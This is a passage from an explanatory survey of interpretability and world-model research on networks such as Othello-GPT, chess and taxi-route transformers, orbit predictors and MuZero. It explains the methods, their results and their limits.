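where $q$ picks out some aspect of the output and $\varphi_2$ predicts that aspect from the world model alone. In Othello, the aspect could be the set of legal moves. The aspect must vary from one input to another, since anything can predict a constant.

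Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was positive. When the researchers fixed that neuron at 0, the network wrote negative text, and when they fixed it at 1, it wrote positive text. The neuron's value doesn't determine the next character, so this world model explains only one aspect of the output. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system is a "local" world model, which holds only for some subjects or situations.

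### Changing the activations and predicting the result

Researchers test the causal condition by editing the activations, using the proposed reading to predict how the output should change, and counting how often the prediction is right. The edits to Othello-GPT's board follow this pattern, and the tests by Lee and colleagues show some of the precautions it needs. They discarded any edit that left the set of legal moves unchanged, because a network that ignored the edit would have passed. They also counted how many errors there would be with no edit. However, they made their test easier by trying ten strengths for each edit on every test case, so whichever strength happened to work could have been chosen.

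Causal abstraction extends the idea from single facts to a whole algorithm. The researcher writes down the steps that the network might be following and checks whether matching changes to the network and to the written algorithm have matching effects. Suppose the algorithm is "keep a board, then list the legal moves". The researcher takes a base game in which D4 is "yours" and a source game in which D4 is "mine", and copies only the part of the activations that supposedly represents D4 from the source game into the base game:

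$$\hat h = \mathcal{A}^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{base}}) + D\,\mathcal{A}(h_{\text{source}})\big)$$

The alignment map $\mathcal{A}$ rewrites the activations so that each variable of the algorithm has its own block of numbers, $D$ selects the block for D4, and $\mathcal{A}^{-1}$ converts the result back into activations. The researcher then changes D4 on the written board in the same way and works out the legal moves. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. Distributed alignment search finds $\mathcal{A}$ by training it to make the outputs match while keeping the network fixed.

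*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the outputs of a network and an algorithm can agree under every matching change without anyone knowing where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. Locating them takes a "constructive" abstraction, which sorts the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for the rest.

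### When the map does the work

The alignment map is trained, so it raises the same worry as a flexible probe. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm counts as an abstraction of almost any network that performs the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer and that some setting of the activations produces each possible output. A complex enough map can then recover the inputs from the activations and produce new activations that give whatever output the algorithm requires, even if the algorithm's steps occur nowhere in the network.

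Their experiments suggest this is also a practical problem. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy on unseen examples was 100% for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. On a simpler task with a small untrained network, accuracy was over 80%.

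Linear maps gave more sensible results. In a model with 410 million parameters, they came close to a perfect match only as the model learned the task. But relying on them means assuming that networks store variables linearly, and the evidence for that is mixed. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be.

Linear probes that classified the squares in Othello-GPT's board as black or white failed to recover the board state. A nonlinear probe recovered it, but may have computed part of it instead of only reading it from the network. Nanda resolved this by relabeling the squares as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, which let a linear probe recover the board. This fix requires someone to think of the right variables.

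### Edits that create unnatural activations

An edit can also mislead by giving the network activations it never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose a network's natural activations are pairs of numbers within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also tested three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search, on real networks, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

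Often this does no harm. If the next layer multiplies the activations by weights $W$, and the unnatural part $v$ satisfies $Wv = 0$, that layer's output stays the same. The harmful cases are those in which the edit switches on part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which four activations $x_1, \dots, x_4$ feed into several units, one of which computes

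$$u = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4)$$

Inputs of class A produce the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit $u$ is 0 for all four, so the network does not normally use it to distinguish A from B. A standard way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the two classes' averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and $u$ becomes 0.5. The network now outputs "A", as the researcher predicted, but only because the edit activated $u$, which is never active for a real A. The same edit can also make the network output a third class, C, in a context where it normally would not, and a researcher who tested only one context would miss this.

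Grant and colleagues reduce the risk by training the alignment map to keep edited activations close to the average of natural activations that have the desired values. In an artificial task, this cut the divergence between edited and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, divergence also fell without a loss of accuracy, as long as the penalty on divergence was mild. They caution that smaller divergences can still activate hidden pathways.

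Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, on the other hand, suggest testing the causal condition on activations that no input would produce, as the Othello edits towards impossible boards do. Those edits must take activations somewhat outside their natural range. But in Grant and colleagues' example, a hidden pathway only has to produce the right one of two answers. In Othello, it would have to produce the set of legal moves on 1,000 impossible boards, averaging well under one error per board. That accuracy is hard to explain as an accident, so this objection weakens the Othello result less than it weakens most results from edits that flip a single answer.

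### Reading without a list of questions

A probe can find only what someone has thought to ask about. Sparse autoencoders avoid starting from a list of questions. As *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) sets out, they approximate the activations $x$ as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction called a "feature", $f_i(x) \ge 0$ measures how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training uses no labels and rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Cao and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs for Othello-GPT's 512 activations, with 8,192 features and roughly 200 active at a time.

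Someone still has to find out what each autoencoder feature means. Cao and colleagues labelled a feature with a fact, such as "D4 is mine", if the fact was true at least 95% of the time when the feature was active. They then rebuilt each board from the labels of all the active features, with F1 scores from 0.46 to 0.94 depending on the design. An early attempt by Huben and colleagues (2024), which Cao and colleagues cite, had found only 9 of 180 board features. A linear probe reads the same board almost perfectly, so a fact missing from an autoencoder's features may still be present in the network. Checking the labels also requires a known state, such as the Othello board.

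Researchers can also replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much worse the network's predictions become. This tests whether the features preserve the information the network uses, although Grant and colleagues found that such reconstructions also differ from natural activations. The features can be useful even without labels. Cao and colleagues built an unlabelled detector that compared one illegal move with one legal move. It ranked the illegal move as more suspicious 68% of the time using raw activations and about 75% of the time using the best autoencoder's features.

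The tensor product probes of Lee and colleagues go the other way and build in more assumptions. They combine the shared square vectors $r_s$ and label vectors $f_c$ into a sum that represents the whole board:

$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}$$

Here $y(s)$ is the label of square $s$. Each label needs only two numbers. One mainly separates empty squares from occupied ones, and the other separates "mine" from "yours". The version that Lee and colleagues analyse most closely uses 52 numbers for each square. With 64 numbers per square, the probe could store all the separate linear probes in another form, so its success would not be evidence of shared structure.

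The probe's 99% accuracy is weak evidence as well. Lee and colleagues created artificial activations by assigning a random vector to every combination of square and label, then adding up the 64 vectors that described a board. A tensor product probe trained on these also reached 99%. The square vectors are better evidence. Although the probe was not given the layout of the board, about 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to squares that touch it. Distance on the board explained 54% of the variation in similarity between the vectors, compared with 24% for the artificial activations. The layout found in the vectors therefore comes partly from the probe and the statistics of Othello boards, and partly from the network.

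Lee and colleagues' probe shows that Othello-GPT's board representation can be split into squares and labels, but they don't claim that the model itself stores the two separately. They had to know beforehand to look for squares and labels.

| Method | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on unseen games | People can recover the fact from the activations | Where the fact came from, and whether the network uses it |
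| Most common label | Lopsided labels don't explain the accuracy | Whether the probe needed a trained network |
| Untrained network | Training made the fact easier to read | Whether the probe learned part of the task itself |
| Raw input | The network made the fact easier to read than it was in the input | Whether the fact affects the output |
| Control task | The probe cannot memorise arbitrary labels as easily as it reads the real ones | How much of the control score is due to the network |
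| Reverse fit | The fact accounts for much of the variation in the activations | Whether later layers use it |
| Editing the activations | Changing the represented fact changes the output as predicted | Whether the edit works through the network's usual mechanism |
| Swaps between inputs, with a linear map | The network responds to the swaps as the written algorithm does | Variables stored nonlinearly, and other algorithms that fit equally well |
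| Swaps between inputs, with an unrestricted map | Very little, since random networks can pass | Almost everything about how the network works |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few features at a time can approximate the activations | What the features mean, and which facts they miss |
| Tensor product probe | The separate readings share parts, such as squares and labels | Whether the network computes with those parts |

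## Whether a trained network holds one coherent state

A state representation is coherent if it treats histories that lead to the same situation alike and distinguishes between different situations. Probes and edits usually test one fact about one position at a time, so a network could pass those tests for the square D4 and still treat the same board differently depending on the order of the moves that led to it.

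Sceptics suspect that many networks predict well without a coherent state. Training rewards any shortcut that works on typical examples, so a network may learn thousands of local rules instead. These rules could agree with the true state almost everywhere in the training data but go wrong outside it. A probe could still score 99% on such a network, because researchers usually test probes on typical examples too.

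### Why legal moves prove little

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simplified Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for $n$ discs, until the grid is full. Lining up four discs doesn't end the game. A move is legal if its column has space, so the state is just the number of discs in each column.

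Now take a "model" that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of one in seven. With $n = 1{,}000$ there are $1{,}001^7$ possible states, and the share of them with no full column is

$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

Every guess is legal in those states, so this guesser would score almost perfectly on a test of how often a model's moves are legal, even though it keeps no record of the board.

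Connect Four, Othello and a street map are all deterministic finite automata, which have a finite set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if two states really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long. Vafa and colleagues show two Connect Four positions with the same legal next moves. The shortest sequence that separates them has four moves, and about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves do not separate them. The Othello openings D3 and C4 likewise differ only in which moves are legal after White's first reply.

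A network that predicted the legal moves exactly after every possible sequence of moves would have recovered the whole game, but one that is right 99.9% of the time may still be far from recovering it.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of move sequences that are legal from the true state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ the set that the network accepts after the history $s$. Networks give every move some probability, so acceptance needs a threshold. In the main results, a network accepts a sequence if it gives every move in it a probability of at least 1%.

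The compression test takes two histories that reach the same state, such as two routes to the same crossing with the same destination. It samples 30 continuations that the network accepts after the first history and checks whether the network also accepts them after the second. The pair scores 0 if the network rejects any of them and 1 otherwise. Compression precision is the average score across pairs.

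The distinction test takes histories $s_1$ and $s_2$ that reach different states, $q_1$ and $q_2$. Let $B^W$ be the shortest sequences that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $B^m$ the shortest that the network accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B^m \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m|}$$

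Recall is the share of real differences that the network captures, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real. The Connect Four guesser treats all histories alike, so it would pass every compression test but have zero recall, which is why both tests are necessary.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to networks trained on taxi routes. Each route lists a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". The true world is a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and the state is the current intersection plus the destination. One network learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points. Another learned from "noisy" shortest routes, which vary as if traffic had changed the travel times. A third learned from random walks.

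| Network | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-route network passes only a tenth of the compression tests, although it scores very well on the older measures. Its next turn is almost always legal, a linear probe finds the taxi's location 91% of the time, and 97% of its routes for new trips are the shortest possible. The random-walk network distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails half of the compression tests. It would have passed all of them if the researchers had compared only the next turn.

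The compression score is very strict, however. Suppose each of the 30 continuations contains 40 turns. A network that wrongly rejected one turn in 1,700, at random, would fail about half the pairs, and one that wrongly rejected one in 520 would fail 90%. The score alone can't distinguish a network whose state is badly incoherent from one that makes rare errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers generated routes between 6,400 random pairs of points and drew the street map that those routes implied. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The random-walk network's map contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and many that would have to pass over other streets. For comparison, the researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real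 one, so the network's mistakes were not just random.

Detours showed the practical harm of lacking one coherent state. At each step, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and let the network continue from there.

| Share of turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid routes, trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
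| Valid routes, trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

At a 1% detour rate, the shortest-route network failed on nearly a third of its trips, even though a probe could recover the taxi's location from its activations. Detours this rare would hardly affect a driver with a map.

### The two Othello networks

The same tests give different results for the two versions of Othello-GPT. The synthetic version, trained on random legal games, had a compression precision of 0.98 and distinction scores of 0.99 and 1.00. These scores are strong evidence that the board state that researchers had read from its activations is coherent. The championship version, trained on human games, had a compression precision of 0.00 and a distinction recall of 0.27.

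That score of zero needs careful interpretation, because a network trained on human games learns which moves people are likely to play, and this can depend on more than the board. Karvonen's chess networks estimated the players' skill from the earlier moves. If two games reach the same board but one contains beginners' mistakes, a good predictor should predict different continuations, which would be a failure on the compression test. The 1% probability threshold adds to the problem, because a legal but foolish move may fall below it.

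The detour test avoids this difficulty because a move's legality doesn't depend on how skilled the players seem. When 1% of moves were replaced at random, the championship network completed 66% of games legally, and when 10% were replaced, it completed 5%. The synthetic network never fell below 97%. The championship network therefore does track unfamiliar positions poorly, though its compression score makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is.

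Vafa and colleagues also gave language models of the time a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it usually gave inconsistent answers about which further clues could be added to each (its compression precision was 0.21). This is another case of high accuracy with low coherence, though it is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable.

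### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

A hand-written chess program with correct rules never makes an illegal move, however unusual the game. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested whether neural networks meet the same standard, which they call soundness. They trained 24 chess networks using six collections of games and four training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the largest collections made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

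The attacker plays White against the network. On each turn it picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a network trained on 10 million random games, this forced an illegal move in 97% of games. A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess failed in just under 40% of games, but those games began with ten moves copied from the training data. After random openings of 20, 40 and 60 moves, the failure rate rose to 67%, 79% and 86%. The network had seemed reliable partly because its moves steered games back towards familiar positions.

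None of the 24 networks was sound. This is the clearest evidence for the sceptics, because a single illegal move disproves soundness regardless of the threshold or probe used. However, an illegal move doesn't show how much of the board the network had wrong at that moment.

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board a probe finds has little to do with the network's choice of move. An attacker that tried to maximise the probe's error, rather than the chance of an illegal reply, was often weaker than one that moved at random. When it did succeed against the Lichess network, the illegal move was legal on the probe's board in only 19% of cases and illegal on both boards in the rest.

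However, they read the board from the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues had found that a probe can still read Othello-GPT's board there after the network has apparently finished using it, and Karvonen changed a chess network's moves by editing its board. Both sets of results would make sense if the network uses the board in its middle layers and the last layer only retains it. They count more against trusting a last-layer probe than against the network having a board that it uses.

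### What a network assumes about a new task

Another way to look for a state model is to teach the network something new and watch how it generalises. People who know chess can learn a new fact about one position and apply it when the same position arises in another game, even if the moves came in a different order. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe, which, despite its name, isn't a classifier trained on activations. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when several fit the examples.

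For Othello, the researchers assign every possible board a random label, 0 or 1. They train the network further on a small set of games with these labels, then record its predictions for other games, and repeat this with many random labellings. Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after history $x$, and $\hat m_D$ the network after training on the small dataset $D$. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

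$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures whether the network respects state, meaning it gives the same answer for two games that reached the same board. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes states, meaning it gives different answers for different boards. On the reported scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

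Vafa and colleagues compared several kinds of network on Othello and on a much simpler world, where an agent moves left or right along a line of five positions. Recurrent networks (RNNs and LSTMs) carry a fixed-size summary from one step to the next, and Mamba networks work similarly. A transformer, the type used for Othello-GPT and chatbots, can instead access every earlier token.

| Network | Line: R-IB / D-IB | Othello: R-IB / D-IB |
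|---|---|---|
| Transformer without earlier training | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| RNN | 0.57 / 0.80 | 0.63 / 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.69 |

On the five-position line, all the trained networks moved legally every time, yet the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting position. In Othello, a transformer pretrained on game records did no better than one that started from random weights. But the top moves of these Othello networks were legal only about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the synthetic Othello-GPT, so their scores don't contradict that network's near-perfect compression.

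The networks tended to mistakenly group together different boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often drew the wrong one, but the wrong board frequently had the same legal moves as the right one. The positions after D3 and after C4 are one such pair. For a network trained only to predict the next move, the difference between such boards matters less at that moment than it will a move later.

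### An orbit predictor and Newton's law

The best-known result in the 2025 paper concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 out of a maximum of 1. When they trained it further to output the force on a planet, it did badly, even for our own solar system.

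Researchers used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find out which law the network's answers implied. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all meaningless. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search returned Newton's law every time.

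The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its force predictions followed no simple law, since a formula search always returns something, even for noise. The comparison was also uneven. The comparison model was given the planet's mass, while the network received only positions. A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier star, so the network had almost no way to infer it. This can't fully explain the result, because three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have calculated from the positions.

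### The reply from Liu and colleagues

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether the network's design had caused the failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. The tokens for two neighbouring positions start training with unrelated random vectors, so the network has to learn from examples that the positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the released network had learned this only roughly. The best linear reading of the token vectors recovered each coordinate with an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

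The trouble was having too many tokens, not too few. In experiments with a simple wave, the error in the learned map followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $D$ is the amount of training data and $V$ the number of different tokens. Doubling the number of tokens makes the error about 2.5 times larger, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for that. The loss concerns geometry rather than location, since every token still identifies its position exactly. A network could in principle rebuild the distances in later layers, but it would have to do so from a poor start.

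Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but small errors build up when the network predicts from its own predictions. Simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off as a result. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from imperfect inputs. Continuous coordinates then gave more accurate orbits than tokens at every amount of data they tried.

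A network with a context window of 100 positions still learned Kepler's description of the orbit rather than Newton's law. It encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.998$) and the force less well (about 0.9). When the researchers cut the window to two positions, the results reversed, with the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9.

Two positions are enough because of the form of Newton's mechanics. If $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ its acceleration, then for a short time step $\Delta t$

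$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network with only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long arc, so to predict well it has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration. By the same formula, the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a linear probe can easily approximate it wherever the activations hold all three.

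Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can represent forces, and they identify a plausible cause of the original network's trouble. But their results also support the observation that accurate prediction alone doesn't produce Newton's law. The force became prominent only when they built in the fact that the next position depends on the last two, which is a substantial part of Newton's theory. They also tested a simpler world, in which every star has the same mass, and used linear probes instead of repeating the inductive bias test. We therefore don't know yet whether the short-window network would generalise in a Newtonian way to a new task.

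The reply also raises a question about the word "coherent". An ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the rest of the orbit, so they make a good state for predicting orbits. The long-window network predicted more accurately than the short-window one. Failing to find Newton's state in a network shows that the network lacks that state, but it may have another.

### Many local rules, one board

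A group that analyzed Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that its method of computing the board state was best described as a "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes one of the rules they found. If the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and neurons in later layers correct the result. It also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

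The transformer architecture suits many partial rules running in parallel. A person following a game updates the previous board after each move, but Othello-GPT completes its record of a board only in its middle layers, and the early layers that process the next move cannot access it. The network therefore has to compute each new board largely from the list of moves, in a fixed number of layers.

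*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* measured how common such rules are. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the board and the latest move, using a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions such as "Is C4 mine?" The trees explained most of the activity ($R^2$ above 0.7) of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one of the layers that select legal moves. When the researchers replaced these neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately.

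They also switched off the neurons that respond to one pattern, for example a diagonal that makes a move on H3 legal. For squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability dropped below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions with that pattern, compared with 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do what their rules describe, but in about two-thirds of the positions with the pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability without them. Other mechanisms must contribute, and some of the known ones, such as circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to the next, aren't short rules.

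The bag of heuristics, which sceptics cite as evidence that Othello-GPT has no real model of the game, is stronger evidence against a model of the transition function than against a model of the state. The synthetic network's scores on the compression and distinction tests make it hard to deny that it models the state. Its local rules, with their errors and corrections, add up to nearly the same board whatever the order of the moves. But where a written program has one flipping rule that works in any direction from any square, the network has a large collection of rules tied to particular squares. These would take much longer to read and could leave gaps in places that nobody has checked.

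### Two sets of rules in one network

General-purpose systems have to deal with many worlds at once, and a network could do this by keeping a separate set of shortcuts for each. *MetaOthello* tested this by training networks on a mixture of two games. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a captured line, so the middle disc of three stays unchanged. Many openings are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards, and the moves alone do not determine which game is being played.

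Networks trained on this mixture mostly used one shared representation of the board. The two games' representations differed most on the squares where the rules were likely to disagree. A small group of components in the middle layers detected these conflicts and indicated which game was more likely. The researchers could change which rules the network followed by adjusting those components during an ambiguous opening. Ordinary Othello initially had 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games, and the researchers could raise that share to 68% or cut it to 1%.

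Disabling the components hardly changed the network's overall performance, and 96% of its predictions still went to legal moves. But the probability it gave to moves that are legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. An average over ordinary games would barely show this increase.

A second variant, DelFlank, removes captured discs from the board and allows moves next to any of the player's own discs. Its games soon diverge from ordinary Othello, and only about 19 in 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal in both games at move 10. On these rare shared sequences, the network's representation favored the ordinary board early on, and the DelFlank board became harder to recover. A probe read the DelFlank board with 67% accuracy, compared with 99% for the ordinary board. The network maintained both interpretations of a move sequence only where the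 training data had made both useful.

### What coherence depends on

In most of these experiments, varied data helped more than realistic data. In Manhattan, random walks take a taxi to places, and through sequences of turns, that no sensible route includes. The amount of data matters too, but it doesn't explain the Manhattan results, because the noisy shortest-route network saw more than ten times as many routes as the shortest-route network and compressed no better. In chess, when Balogh and Jelasity increased the number of random training games from 500,000 to 10 million, an opponent moving at random forced an illegal move in 67% of games instead of 95%. Their strongest attacker still succeeded nearly every time.

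The network's design also matters, but no design was best on every task. The LSTM respected state best on the five-position line and worst among the trained networks on Othello. Transformers have little need to summarise the past, because they can look up any earlier token. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried to create that need through training. Alongside the transformer, they trained a small network to predict the transformer's next activations $h_{t+1}$ from only the transformer's current activations $h_t$ and the next token. This rewards the transformer for putting everything relevant about the past into $h_t$.

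A repeat of the random-walk experiment used six passes through the data instead of one. The last column gives valid routes when detours replaced 75% of turns.

| Training objective | Compression | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 85% |
| Next several tokens (MTP) | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next several tokens (JTP) | 0.32 | 87% |
| Next token and next activations | 0.71 | 95% |

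The new objective gave the best compression, and longer training seems to have helped even the ordinary network, which scored 0.50 in the original study. But networks that compressed better did not always handle detours better. MTP handled detours as well as the new objective did, yet compressed no better than the ordinary network. JTP compressed far worse than the ordinary network but handled detours slightly better. A low compression score therefore does not reliably predict how a network will perform in unexpected situations, and detours are worth testing directly.

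The task limits what the other two can achieve, because training gives a network no reason to distinguish situations that never require different predictions. In random legal Othello games, every disc eventually affects the predictions, and a network trained on these synthetic games tracks nearly all of them. A network trained on human games also benefits from tracking strategy and skill, and it is rarely tested on the unusual positions where its grasp of the rules is weak. A network that predicts orbits needs only the ellipse, unless it must also predict the force.

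## What can be read in systems that plan

A learned model can leave out facts that never affect its predictions, and this matters more in a system that plans. MuZero's planner compares hidden states, so any fact missing from them is also missing from its plans. In the chess program Leela Chess Zero, by contrast, people can see the position directly but have to decode how the network chooses a move.

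### What MuZero's hidden state has to contain

To train the functions that encode MuZero's hidden state, step it forward and make predictions from it, Schrittwieser and colleagues took stretches of recorded play, encoded the position at time $t$, stepped the hidden state through the next five real actions, and compared the predictions with what had happened:

$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \Big[ l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

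The target $u$ is the reward the game gave. In board games, $z$ is the final result, and in Atari games it is the next few rewards plus an estimate of what follows. The target $\pi$ is the share of MuZero's search visits that went to each move. The last term discourages large weights. No term requires the hidden state to preserve the board or the screen. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the score on the screen doesn't affect future rewards, so the network can drop it. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi.

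Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the theory behind this kind of training. Let $\pi$ now stand for a policy, meaning any way of choosing actions, and let $v$ be any function that gives each state a number. Planners of this type repeatedly compute the Bellman update

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big]$$

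which is the expected reward for the next action $a$ plus the value of the next state $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ just below 1. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them.

Suppose a lift takes a delivery robot to the north or the south corridor with equal probability, and the robot can deliver its parcel from either, so both are worth 10. Ignoring the discount, the update is 10. A model in which the lift always goes north also gives 10, although it predicts the wrong corridor half the time. If the south corridor has a wet floor, a second value function might assign it only 4 because the robot could fall. The true update is then 7 but the faulty model still gives 10, so it is no longer equivalent to the true model. However, training does not supply that second function if the reward does not depend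 on falls.

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies and functions shrinks the set of equivalent models until only the true one remains, but the set can shrink slowly. In a world with 100 states and four actions, the transition probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. Their bound still allows as many as 36,000 of these to remain free after ten independent functions are tested on every action.

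They consider this freedom an advantage, because a network of limited size can use its capacity for what planning requires. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise credits the principle with producing models that ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. This freedom is also a safety risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact that the system needs to choose a safe action.

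### Decoding the positions MuZero imagines

The theory shows only what MuZero may leave out. To see what it keeps, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues trained it on MountainCar in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021). In this task, a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The true state is the car's position and velocity, and MuZero's hidden state had four numbers. The researchers plotted the hidden states and found most of the layout of the true states, stretched so that states of similar value lay close together.

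They then traced one successful run through the hidden space twice, once by encoding every real observation and once by encoding only the first and using the dynamics function to predict the later states. The two paths should have coincided, but the predicted one moved into a different region. A probe trained on encoded observations might therefore be inaccurate on predicted states, which are the ones the planner compares.

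*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) attached a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the game. The decoder recovered the boards of 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row) well after a few imagined moves, but the boards were blurred after 20. It did worse on Atari games. In Breakout it missed the ball even with no imagined steps, and in Ms. Pacman it could not clearly show any moving object. The displayed scores also tended to blur with more imagined steps. One would expect this of something that doesn't affect future rewards, but small details blurred in general.

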